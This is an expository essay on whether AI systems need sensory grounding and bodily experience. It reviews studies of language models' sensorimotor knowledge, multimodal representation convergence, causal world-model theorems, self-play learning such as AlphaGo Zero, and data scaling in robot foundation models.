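In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (2025), Xu, Peng and colleagues tested a much wider range of concepts. They used existing ratings, in which thousands of people had scored about 4,442 English words on 18 scales, such as how pleasant the word is, how much one experiences it by smell and how much one experiences it by moving the legs. They gave instructions similar to the raters' to four models from 2023. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had learned from text alone, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had apparently also learned from images.

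For each model and scale, the researchers compared how closely the model agreed with individual people to how closely individual people agreed with each other. The table shows the number of cases in which they found no evidence that the model's agreement was lower.

| Type of scale | GPT-4 | The other three models |
|---|---|---|
| Not directly about senses or movement | 7 of 7 | 9 of 21 |
| Senses | 4 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
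| Movement | 2 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

These models therefore learned a lot from text alone about which words are pleasant or exciting, but much less about how people experience things with their bodies. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is because people seldom describe movements in words, or because knowledge of movements depends more on having made them.

They also found that GPT-4 improved over GPT-3.5 most on scales closely related to vision. How closely a scale related to vision accounted for 70 percent of the variation in improvement between scales, compared with 26 percent for Gemini and PaLM. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, welcome such comparisons as a way to separate what language and the senses contribute to concepts.

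But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in much more than its training on pictures, and two results suggest that general ability mattered too. GPT-4's answers about taste matched people's as closely as people's matched each other's, although pictures reveal little about taste and GPT-3.5 had done badly on it. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained on text, performed about as well as GPT-4. The text probably already contained some of what the older models had failed to learn.

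Further training can also help. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a study in which models improved substantially after training on some of the human ratings. *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (2026) uses such ratings for nearly 40,000 English words and tests whether the learning carries over to Dutch words and to ordinary questions about the senses. The ratings are only numbers paired with words, so any improvement from them came through symbols and did not require the model to smell or touch anything.

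### Adding pictures

*Symbols and grounding in large language models* proposes comparing text-only models with grounded ones. If nobody can measure a difference between their concepts, there is little reason to think grounding matters for the question at hand.

This comparison has become harder to make because today's leading models learn from pictures from the start and have no matching text-only versions. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) therefore used smaller models from the Chinese company Alibaba, comparing Qwen3, which handles only text, with Qwen3-VL, which also handles images. The text-only model's ratings of words matched people's more closely at both sizes tested, with correlations of 0.703 against 0.517 for the larger pair and 0.507 against 0.457 for the smaller. The paired models may differ in other ways, and the research concerned abstract concepts, where pictures should help least.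 Still, the result shows that adding vision doesn't automatically make a model's concepts more like people's.

In *Seeing What Tastes Good*, Oneata, Elliott and Frank (2025) tested whether a model's internal activity revealed properties of objects, such as a rose's red color and sweet smell. Models trained on both images and text did slightly better than language models. Models trained only on images did about as well as language models, even on what an object is for. Text and pictures therefore seem to contain much of the same information about common objects.

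Training on images may change how a model uses its knowledge. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (2025) examined questions that require knowing, for instance, that a dog is an animal. Models with image training often answered better than their text-only counterparts, although both had much the same knowledge of categories. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) removed from the models' internal activity a component that image training had shaped. The models then did worse on written problems about space, but not on those about logic. They had been using something from their visual training to reason about text, though this doesn't show that a model without such training would fail.

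There is less evidence about sound and touch than about vision. Most comparisons cover only vision, and recordings of how things feel are much rarer online than pictures.

### Whether text and pictures lead to the same concepts

Huh and colleagues reported in 2024 that networks trained on text and networks trained on pictures organise their concepts more similarly as they improve. This is evidence against the idea that sight provides something text cannot, because such a difference should lead the networks to organise their concepts differently. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) recounts that more capable language models matched large vision models more closely, although the two kinds had learned from separate data. Huh and colleagues' Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that good models approach one shared representation of the world, whatever kind of data they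 learn from.

*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains that the test compares which items each model places close together. For example, a researcher might give a vision model photographs and a language model their captions. If the vision model places a husky closer to a wolf than to a teapot, the researcher checks whether the language model does the same with the captions.

High similarity scores can mislead. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) cites an argument by Gröger and colleagues that larger models have more room for accidental correlations, which could look like agreement about the world. After correcting for this, they still found agreement about which items are close neighbours, but much less about the overall arrangement. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that untrained language models, with random settings, were more similar to each other (0.864)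 than trained ones were (0.612). Some of the similarity must therefore come from the networks' shared design.

A shared design cannot easily explain a result from November 2026. For each word, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) finds the direction in a model's internal activity that most increases its tendency to produce that word. The sets of directions in language and vision models mostly match after a single rotation, which the researchers fitted using only some of the words. They then took a word's direction from a text-only model, rotated it and added it to the internal activity for one part of an image in a model that handles both images and text. This changed the object the model reported in that part of the image only.

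This resembles Harnad's dictionary with a few entries filled in. Once some words are linked to pictures, the structure learned from text helps to place the others. Many linked words may still be needed, because fixing a rotation in n dimensions takes up to n − 1 matched directions, and these networks can have thousands of dimensions. The model that received the rotated direction had also learned from text, which may have made the match easier.

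Language may have a special role in this agreement. *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) compared 58 models of three kinds, each trained on one type of data, and found that the other two kinds move towards the language models more than the language models move towards them. One plausible reason is that people with working senses wrote the text. They had already sorted the world into categories such as dogs, wolves and teapots, and a language model learns those categories from what they wrote. Harnad suggests something similar in *Language writ large*, a dialogue with ChatGPT. He still holds that language models lack grounding, but thinks constraints inherent in human language at large scale may explain some of their success.

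### What text conveys and what it leaves out

Text is best at conveying how things relate to each other, such as which are similar, which are larger, what kinds they belong to and what causes what. The blind person's circle of colours and the language model's map of the world both consist of such relations. Relations alone don't determine which thing in the world each word refers to, but text can help with that too. A blind person who has read that red light has a wavelength of roughly 620 to 750 nanometres could identify a red shirt with a light meter. The person still needs a measurement, which any suitable instrument can provide.

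Text also leaves out details that people rarely write down. People call both cherries and raspberries "red", although their shades differ, and few mention that a bear is larger than a cow. More text doesn't help if it repeats the same coarse words. Text leaves out the most about movement, because people can ride a bicycle without being able to say how they keep their balance.

No study of ratings can show whether a model has anything like the experience of seeing red. When Xu and colleagues first asked the models how strongly they experienced things through the senses, the models answered that they had no bodies, so the researchers had to ask how strongly people experience those things instead. A perfect score on that question would show complete knowledge of what people report, but a being that had never sensed anything might also have that knowledge.

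Text is also a slow way to learn such things. A sighted toddler can learn what a banana looks like by seeing one, while Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a model like GPT-3 learns from as much text as a person could read in 20,000 years.

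## Learning from records and learning by acting

A language model has only records of what people saw, did and wrote, however much it reads. A model trained on video also has only records. A learner that can act can also learn by changing something and seeing what happens. Some defenders of the developmental claim think nothing can replace this.

### A survey and an experiment

Suppose 200 members of a gardening club grow tomatoes, half in sunny gardens and half in shady ones. A sunny garden has a 90 percent chance of a good harvest and a shady one has a 30 percent chance. The club shop sells a plant food that has no effect on the harvest. Sunshine makes people keener gardeners, so 80 of the 100 members with sunny gardens use the plant food, compared with 20 of the 100 with shady gardens. The table shows the expected number of good harvests.

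| | Sunny gardens | Shady gardens | All gardens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members who use plant food | 72 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 78 of 100 |
| Members who don't | 18 of 20 | 24 of 80 | 42 of 100 |

A newcomer who surveys the club without asking about sunlight sees only the last column and concludes that the plant food raises the chance of a good harvest by 36 percentage points. A survey of a million such gardens would give the same wrong answer with a smaller margin of error. Sunlight is a hidden common cause, or confounder, because it affects both the harvest and the use of plant food.

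Next year, the newcomer tosses a coin for each garden to decide whether it gets plant food. About 50 sunny and 50 shady gardens get it, and they produce 45 + 15 = 60 good harvests. The 100 gardens without it also produce about 60. Researchers write the survey's result as P(good harvest | food) = 0.78 and the experiment's as P(good harvest | do(food)) = 0.60, where "do" marks an intervention. If the club gave everyone free plant food, someone relying on the survey would expect 78 percent of harvests to be good, but the figure would stay at 60 percent.

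Observers can sometimes avoid this mistake. If the newcomer had recorded sunlight, the survey would have shown a 90 percent success rate in sunny gardens and 30 percent in shady ones, with or without plant food. But the newcomer would first have had to suspect that sunlight mattered. Acting doesn't guarantee the right answer either, because a gardener who used the food only on sunny beds would also be misled. The coin works because it breaks the link between sunlight and plant food, and it works just as well if somebody else tosses it.

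### Records of experiments

Anyone who reads about the coin-toss trial in the club's newsletter can therefore learn what the newcomer learned. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) make the same point about language models in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. The internet contains scientific papers and accounts of people debugging programs, which report the results of interventions even though a model only reads about them.

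Lampinen and colleagues also tested whether a learner can learn from records how to experiment. They trained an agent to imitate an expert program on a task with five linked variables, A to E, whose links changed every round. The expert set each variable in turn, observed which others changed, and used the results to make one variable as large as possible. D never affected E in the training records, but it did in the tests, where changing D was often the best way to raise E. The agent ran its own experiments, found the new link and got close to the maximum reward.

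In a harder version with ten variables, a cue showed which five were relevant. The agent learned to experiment on only those five, even when it had never seen that combination in the records.

The researchers then tried Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. It had to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. They gave it four worked examples in which the answer was always one of the same two features. It could then solve cases where the answer was the third feature, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

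These were small problems with few possible experiments, and Lampinen and colleagues expect learners that also practise to be more reliable. The agent had to intervene during the test, because watching the variables was not enough to discover the new links. A learner can therefore learn from records how to experiment and what past experiments found, but it can't always use them to answer a question that nobody has tested. When it can't, someone has to run the experiment, though it doesn't have to be the learner.

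### What a capable agent must know

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that copes with enough changes to its environment must have learned about causes, not just shortcuts that happen to work. They considered an agent that makes a decision, such as a diagnosis, without altering the thing it is deciding about. Researchers may fix or shift any variable in the environment, or choose at random among such changes, and they tell the agent what they have done. If the agent still makes the best decision every time, researchers can work out from its decisions which variables cause which, and how strongly, among all those that affect its success. If it does slightly worse than the best, they can work out an approximate causal model, with an error roughly proportional to the shortfall.

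The proof uses the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose the chance of a good tomato harvest is 0.9 in sunny gardens and 0.3 in the rest, and an adviser recommends tomatoes only when the overall chance is above one half. As the share of sunny gardens rises from zero, a perfect adviser starts recommending tomatoes when the share passes one third, because 0.9 × 1/3 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.5. We can learn something about how much sunlight matters from that switching point, and we can work out the whole model from enough such points. The theorem covers "almost all" decision problems, and the exceptions are finely balanced cases in which a cause has no effect on the expected result.

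Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment. To judge their risks without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. A medical AI that did equally well would need the same knowledge.

The theorem's main assumption is very demanding, since no person or machine copes with every possible change. Richens and Everitt expect an agent robust to fewer changes to need less complete causal knowledge. Their result covers what an agent must know but not how it learns this. Observations generally can't reveal what causes what without further assumptions, so the training data must contain interventions or the learner must start with a suitable prior.

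A second theorem deals with agents whose actions do change their environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent competent at enough long goals must contain a world model, by which they mean knowledge of how likely each action is to lead to each next situation. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people also use the term more loosely, for video generators and learned simulators. Under the stricter definition, the map of cities inside Llama 2 would not count by itself, because it contains places but not the consequences of actions.

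They propose that an agent's choices between goals reveal its knowledge. Suppose a robot will push a sticky door 100 times and can pursue one of two goals, either that the door opens at most k times or that it opens more than k times. A competent robot chooses the likelier goal. If it switches from the second goal to the first as k increases to about 70, an observer can infer from its choices, without looking inside the robot, that the door opens on about 70 percent of pushes.

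The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of situations, all of which the agent can fully observe and can reach from any other. The rules must not change. The agent faces goals made of up to n steps, and its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If an action has a probability p of leading to a certain result, the agent's choices reveal p with an error of at most

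√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Suppose p is 0.5 and the agent succeeds half as often as it could. If it does this on all goals of up to 101 steps, the error is at most 0.1. If it does this on all goals of up to 10,001 steps, the error is at most 0.01. An agent that often fails but still does reasonably well at long goals must therefore know its environment accurately.

But the researchers also proved that an agent with only immediate goals may not need a world model. This fits Brooks's robots, which fetched cans by reacting to what was in front of them but could not plan a journey.

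Richens and colleagues tried the method on agents in an artificial environment with 20 situations and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. The method still recovered fairly accurate models from their choices, and the average error fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to cases involving randomness and to agents that can't observe their whole environment.

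Both theorems imply that an agent can't be good at long tasks in a place it knows nothing about, which is a sensible part of the view that intelligence depends on an environment. How hard the place is to learn about therefore matters as much as the quality of the learning method. Neither theorem implies that an agent uses its model to plan or that it needs a body.

### How much data a child sees

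Yann LeCun ran AI research at Meta for 12 years before founding a company, AMI, to build world models. He thinks language models can't learn enough about the physical world because text carries too little data. In 2024, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he compared a language model's training text with the visual data that reaches a child's brain. He estimated the training text at about 10¹³ tokens, or word fragments, of two bytes each, which would take a person 170,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours.

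LeCun has since revised both sides of the comparison. Gamble's *AI for the Real World* reports that LeCun now assumes one byte per second per optic nerve fibre, with about a million fibres per eye. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* gives his newer figure for text, which covers everything on the internet. The table shows the calculation for both versions.

| | 2024 figures | Later figures |
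|---|---|---|
| Bytes per second from both eyes | 20 million | 2 million |
| Bytes in 57.6 million seconds | 1.15 × 10¹⁵ | 1.15 × 10¹⁴ |
| Bytes of text | 2 × 10¹³ | 10¹⁴ |
| Child's bytes divided by text bytes | 58 | 1.2 |

The child's large advantage has almost disappeared. Some estimates of the optic nerves' capacity are lower still, at 1 to 10 megabits a second, which would put the child behind. LeCun still finds it striking that a small child has taken in about as much data as all the text on the internet. But the argument can't depend on a ratio that changes so much with the assumptions.

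A more basic objection is that bytes don't measure information. In LeCun's calculation, an hour of staring at a ceiling counts for as many bytes as an hour of watching someone cook. Le (2025) reports LeCun's answer in *Model Distillation*: video is more repetitive than text, but a system that learns by prediction needs repetition. This is true, because a learner can predict part of a scene only if it is related to the rest. A screen of random dots would supply plenty of bytes, but a system would learn nothing from it. But then the usefulness of the data depends on how much of it is predictable and worth predicting, which a byte count doesn't measure.

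Blind children are also a problem for the argument, because they receive almost none of these bytes yet learn to speak, reason and even understand how colour works. Vision therefore can't be what makes a child intelligent. But blind children do touch, hear and move around, and LeCun's count leaves out all of this. Held and Hein thought such active movement was essential to their kittens' sight.

For language alone, however, Frank (2023) estimates that language models receive 10,000 to 100,000 times as much data as children do. He lists possible explanations for the gap, including that children already have some concepts, take in information from several senses and talk with people who respond. The gap is consistent with LeCun's view, but also with the view that evolution gave children a better prior.

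### Learning from video without predicting every pixel

LeCun's practical proposal does not depend on the byte count. A language model can give a probability to every possible next token because the number of tokens is limited, but a video has too many possible next frames to list. When a bottle falls, a viewer knows that it will land and may splash, but not where each drop will go. A model that must predict a single value for every pixel tends to average the possibilities, which produces a blur.

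His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A network called an encoder turns a video into numbers that describe it more abstractly. The training procedure hides part of the video, and a second network learns to predict the encoder's numbers for the hidden part. Because the prediction doesn't have to reproduce the pixels, the encoder can leave out the positions of the drops and keep the fall of the bottle. But the encoder could also make its numbers easy to predict by giving every video the same ones, which would be useless, so the designers have to add a way to prevent this.

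Meta's V-JEPA 2 learned in this way from more than a million hours of internet video. The survey *World Models* (2026) reports that the model correctly identified the movement in 77.3 percent of short clips in the Something-Something v2 test. In a test with kitchen videos, the person's next action was among the model's top five guesses about 40 percent of the time.

The researchers then trained a version on less than 62 hours of video from robot arms, along with the arms' movements. According to *V-JEPA 2* (2025), this version could plan how to grasp and move objects in places it had not seen, if people supplied intermediate goals. It needed no rewards and no training on the particular tasks.

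V-JEPA 2 was trained on about 16,000 hours of video for each hour of data showing the effects of a robot's actions. This is good evidence that training on video can provide much of a world model and that a little data about actions can make it useful. People collected the action data by steering the robot arms by remote control. As in the experiments of Lampinen and colleagues, the model could learn from a record of someone else's interventions and did not need to act itself.

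The result also weakens LeCun's comparison with children. V-JEPA 2 trained on a million hours of video, more than 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, but it can do very little of what a four-year-old can. The amount of video is evidently not the main difference, although internet video is a poor substitute for a child's own view and better methods may learn more from it.

### AlphaGo Zero

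DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned without any records of human games. The version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 had first learned to predict the moves of strong human players. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave the new program only the rules and the positions of the stones. It started with random moves and improved by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards.

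The program had one neural network, which looked at a position and produced two things, a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who would win. Learning went through a cycle:

1. Before each move, the program explored 1,600 possible continuations, which took about 0.4 seconds. It used the network to decide which ones were worth exploring.
2. This search usually found a better move than the network's first guess, and the program played it.
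3. At the end of the game, the rules determined the winner.
4. The training procedure adjusted the network to predict the moves that the search had preferred, and the winner.
5. The improved network made the next searches better, and the cycle began again.

After playing against itself for 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee. After three days, it beat that version by 100 games to 0. The researchers then trained a larger network from scratch for about 40 days and 29 million games. This network beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master had learned partly from human games and had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

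Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. It was better than AlphaGo Zero at predicting human experts' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. Through self-play, AlphaGo Zero discovered many standard human opening sequences, then new ones that it came to play more often. It learned surprisingly late about ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners study early.

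Go's exact rules and clear score made this possible. The rules gave the program a perfect simulator, so it could try a move and know exactly what the board would look like. Nothing outside the board affected the result, so there was no hidden factor like the sunlight. The program could use the score to judge its games without a human. Because it played against itself, its opponent was always about as good as it was.

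The program never had to learn how a move changes the board. In most activities, learning what effect an action will have is the hard part. A later DeepMind program, MuZero, learned its own model for planning and played Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) at a similar level. But it still practised in games where a computer applied the exact rules and determined the winner.

### The era of experience

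David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, think AI should return to this way of learning in less artificial settings. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that imitation has given language models great breadth, but that new theorems and technologies lie outside the human data. They add that developers have used, or soon will have used, most of the high-quality data that could improve a strong model. An agent that generates its own data does not run out, and the data improves as the agent does.

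Silver and Sutton propose four changes. An agent should learn from a continuous stream of experience lasting months or years, rather than from short conversations. It should act on its environment and observe it directly, as well as talking to people. It should plan and reason using what it has experienced, not only by imitating human thought. And its rewards should come from the consequences of its actions. For example, an agent that writes cake recipes should be rewarded for how the cake tastes to people who eat it, because someone who only reads the recipe is guessing. They think that an agent rewarded for a reader's approval can't discover recipes that the reader fails to appreciate.

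They also imagine an agent trained on the thoughts of people who lived 5,000 years ago. It might have explained physical events by spirits, and it could have corrected itself only by testing ideas against the world. They allow this environment to be digital, and an agent could run a distant telescope or laboratory through a computer. Their strong case for learning by acting therefore doesn't require the agent to have a body.

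*Experience Is More Than Reward* objects that Silver and Sutton don't explain which observations should count as rewards, or what to do when rewards conflict. Silver and Sutton suggest that a network could combine signals such as heart rate and sleep into a reward, and adjust the mixture based on the user's satisfaction. This may work for fitness advice, but such a reward is far less clear than the score in Go. For example, a user's resting heart rate can fall because of a new drug rather than better fitness.

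Their best example comes from mathematics, where software can check every step of a proof exactly. DeepMind's AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and used such software to generate about 100 million more. In 2024, it reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Language models now practise mathematics and programming in a similar way, and in 2026 AI systems proved several famous conjectures. These systems learn both from records and by acting, because they start with human text and then practise.

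Silver has since left DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence, a company that aims to do without human text. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by one of its investors, Huang and Lin describe a "superlearner" that would discover everything through its own experience, starting with basic movements. AlphaGo Zero shows that this can work in Go. In a larger world, an agent that starts with random actions might almost never receive a reward, and human text would save it a lot of time.

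AI has been less successful where practice is slow and nobody can simulate it exactly. In the April 2026 lecture *World Models*, LeCun (2026) asked why AI can write code and win mathematical olympiads but can't clear a dinner table or learn to drive in 20 hours. The difficulty of checking results doesn't fully explain this, because anyone can see whether a table is clear. Each attempt to clear one also takes minutes and may break a plate, while a computer can check many formal proofs in that time.

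A model can also learn to act as the simulator. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a language model to predict how digital environments respond to an agent's actions, so that other agents can practise with it instead of the real environment. However, an agent may learn tricks that work only because the predictions are wrong, and developers still need some experience from the real environment to find those errors.

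Silver and Sutton accept that experience in the physical world takes time, and think this may slow AI's self-improvement. Their example is a new drug, which still needs trials in people even if an AI designed it. A company can run many trials at once, but that doesn't shorten the time it takes to see what a drug does to people who take it for five years.

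## What robots show about physical skill and data

LeCun's puzzle about the dinner table predates language models. In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could easily match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox. If machines lack physical skill because nobody has recorded enough of it, engineers can make the recordings, but these will not be enough if a mind can gain such skill only through a body of its own.

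### Why easy things are hard

*Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), by Physical Intelligence, an American company that develops AI models for robots, offers two explanations. One is that evolution adapted human brains well to physical work, because our ancestors handled objects every day and never did calculus, so people barely notice how difficult physical work is. Brooks relied on the same idea when he built robots that reacted to their surroundings instead of planning.

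The other explanation is that text leaves out most physical skill, such as how to move an arm while scrubbing a greasy pan. Even with an expert violinist's advice, a pupil still has to practise. People also leave out much of what they could put into words. In *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics*, Paxton (2026) gives the example of asking a robot to put away the groceries without saying where the milk goes.

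Both explanations could be true, but they suggest different remedies. If evolution gave people a prior for physical work and machines lack it, designers may have to find a substitute. If the problem is missing data, existing learning methods should work once somebody collects it.

Moravec's paradox is an observation about which tasks surprised people, not a law. People rarely remark on tasks that are easy for both humans and machines, or hard for both. Face recognition is one exception to the paradox. It is an ancient ability that people use without effort, yet computers became very good at it once they had millions of labelled photographs. This favours the explanation that machines struggle with such tasks because they lack recorded examples.

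### From a camera image to a movement

Most recent attempts to supply the missing data use a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, compares the arrival of Google's RT-2 in July 2023 to that of GPT-3 in language. According to Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Google started with a language model that could already interpret images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. When someone asks such a robot to move a banana to the number 3 on a table, it goes through a cycle:

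1. The cameras take a picture of the table.
2. The model converts the picture and the instruction into lists of numbers that one network can process together.
3. The network outputs a movement. It has already learned from the web what bananas and numerals look like. For a typical arm, the output is seven numbers, three for how far the gripper should move, three for how it should turn and one for opening or closing it.
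4. Conventional software calculates the joint angles that will put the gripper there, and the motors turn the joints.
5. The cameras take a new picture, and the cycle starts again.

The largest version of RT-2 needed four AI chips outside the robot and produced only one to three commands a second, which is too slow to stop a glass from slipping. Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, describes one solution in *Helix*. A slower network interprets the scene and the instruction, and a faster one uses the result to issue 200 commands a second. In the later Helix 02, the fast network also receives signals from fingertip touch sensors and palm cameras, and it controls every joint from the legs to the fingers.

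Training adjusts the model to reduce the error in its predictions of what a demonstrator did next. A common measure of this error is ‖a* − â‖², the squared distance between the demonstrator's movement a* and the predicted movement â. This measure works poorly when several movements are equally good. If half the demonstrators reach around a cup on the left and half on the right, the prediction with the smallest average error is the average of the two paths, which hits the cup. Many designs therefore generate one likely movement rather than the average, for much the same reason that LeCun's video models avoid predicting every pixel.

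The most direct source of demonstrations is teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot by remote control. It records exactly what the motors did, but each hour of data takes up a person and a robot for an hour. Hand-held devices are cheaper. For *RDT2*, researchers recorded more than 10,000 hours of household tasks with a portable hand-held device.

Video of people costs even less to collect, but it contains no motor commands, and a human hand differs from a robot's gripper. Figure's *Project Go-Big* reports that robots learned to navigate cluttered rooms from first-person human video alone. Physical Intelligence found that a model could learn to handle objects from human video without any special mechanism for translating between human and robot bodies, but only if its earlier training had included enough varied robot data.

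Robots can also practise. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a network for controlling the body that trained in more than 200,000 simulated environments at once. The designers varied the simulated physics so that the network would not depend on details that differ in a real robot. Other companies let real robots try a task repeatedly and reward the successful attempts. This improves speed and reliability, but it takes time and the robots sometimes break dishes.

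### Removing the physical data

If missing records are the main problem, a model without physical data should do much worse than an otherwise similar model that has it. Physical Intelligence tested this on everyday tasks that the roboticist Benjie Holson had proposed as a "Robot Olympics". The tasks included opening a lock with a key, making a peanut butter sandwich, washing a greasy pan and turning a sock inside out.

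The company adapted its model π0.6, which had already trained on many other robot tasks, by giving it new demonstrations, usually less than nine hours per task. The adapted model succeeded in 52 percent of attempts on average and completed 72 percent of the steps. The company also adapted a standard vision-language model, which had learned from web text and images but not from robots. That model never completed a task and averaged 9 percent progress.

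Web knowledge and a few hours of practice data were therefore not enough for that model. However, Physical Intelligence chose and adapted both systems itself, and a company has more reason to get the best out of its own product than out of the alternative. The two systems may also have differed in more than their training data, and the result doesn't rule out that another general model could do the tasks.

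The robot's body set some limits that no data could remove. Its gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, so it could not turn the shirt the right way out. It also could not peel an orange without a tool. But data did make up for missing force sensors. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, Holson says he expected the key and peanut butter tasks to require these sensors, but the robots managed with cameras and more demonstrations.

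Figure ran a larger test, taking its robots into 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area without first collecting any data there. Adcock (2026), the company's chief executive, announced the results on 17 September with a write-up, *Helix 2.5: Zero-Shot 30-Home Generalization*. The table gives the results as reported in 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), a Chinese technology press account.

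| Task | Successful trials | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Make a bed | 94 of 140 | 67% |
| Fold four towels and put them in a basket | 87 of 140 | 62% |
| Put 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 56 of 140 | 40% |
| All tasks | 237 of 420 | 56% |

A trial counted as a failure if the robot left a single toy on the floor, ran out of time or needed a person to step in for safety, so the robot was better at each step than its overall success rates suggest. If every item in a trial had the same independent chance of success, a rate of 62 percent for four towels would mean about 89 percent per towel, and 40 percent for 14 toys would mean about 94 percent per toy.

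Helix 2.5 was pre-trained on Index, Figure's collection of recorded human behaviour. An otherwise identical model without this pre-training succeeded about 9 percent of the time. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* explains that both models had the same architecture and the same data for the three tasks, collected elsewhere. Both had therefore been trained on these kinds of task, and "zero-shot" in Figure's title means that the homes and objects were new to them.

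The difference of 47 percentage points is far too large to be due to chance, and 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that the evaluation was blind. However, no outsider has repeated the test, and Figure chose the homes and the chores. The model without Index started from random settings, with no pre-training. The test therefore shows that pre-training on recordings of human behaviour works much better than no pre-training, but not that it works better than pre-training on web images or robot data. Physical Intelligence's comparison partly addresses this limitation, because its weaker model did have web training.

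### More data and different bodies

Figure also trained models on one, two, four and eight times a starting amount of Index data. The error in predicting the robot's next movement fell with each doubling, and the first three results predicted the fourth almost exactly. This is weaker evidence about housework, because Figure measured success in the homes only with and without Index, not at each amount of data. Nobody yet knows how much a given fall in prediction error raises the share of beds that the robot makes properly.

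The company Generalist AI had found a similar pattern in November 2025. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* describes a model trained on 270,000 hours of people and robots handling objects in homes, warehouses and workplaces. The company predicts the model's error on a new task with a power law:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

Here D is the amount of pre-training data, L is the error after the model has also trained on the task, and D_c and α are constants fitted to the results. Each doubling of the data multiplies the error by 2^(−α). If α were 0.1, for example, a doubling would reduce the error by about 7 percent, and halving the error would take about 1,000 times as much data.

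Models with one billion parameters soon stopped benefiting from more data, while those with six or seven billion continued to improve. Generalist AI suggests that physical skill requires more computation than people expect, which would fit the evolutionary explanation of Moravec's paradox. The company's best success rates, up to 99 percent on some tasks, came from combining all the pre-training data with more than 550 hours of task-specific data. According to 极客公园, the company further increased the data and model size for its later models, GEN-1 and GEN-1.5.

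A four-year-old is still far more versatile than either V-JEPA 2 or GEN-0 after much less experience, even though all of GEN-0's data shows hands or grippers at work. Missing data therefore explains much of Moravec's paradox, but probably not all of it.

An AI model can control types of robot it has no data from, which suggests that physical skill isn't tied to the body that acquired it. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) reports tests of this with Dream-1, a model released in October 2026. The team's previous model had needed only 30 minutes of data from a new type of robot before it could do tasks it had never practised on that robot. With no such data, Dream-1 controlled 27 unfamiliar robots in simulation and a range of real ones, including the PR2, a research robot that first appeared 18 years earlier. Testers in several countries recorded Dream-1 stacking cups, folding a box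 and sorting sweets.

The clips show that such transfer is possible, but because Dream Labs selected them, they don't show how often it works. All the robots had two arms with simple pincer grippers, so the result is little evidence of whether the same skill would carry over to a five-fingered hand, let alone to an octopus's arms.

### Language models that move robots

Physical Intelligence argued in 2025 that language models cannot provide physical skill by themselves because their training text does not contain it. Berman, Ilie and colleagues reported results consistent with this in *Claude plays robotics* (July 2026). They asked language models to do simulated kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove, by specifying each movement of a robot arm. The models succeeded between 0 and 5.5 percent of the time. They did far better when they could supervise a vision-language-action model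 that produced the movements.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, that September. Williams reports that it briefly ranked first in RoboDojo, a test of robot control, ahead of an earlier model from Physical Intelligence. Using a cheap robot arm and brushes, Astra painted a recognisable Golden Gate Bridge after several attempts. It specified exactly where the gripper should go, which earlier language models had mostly left to other software.

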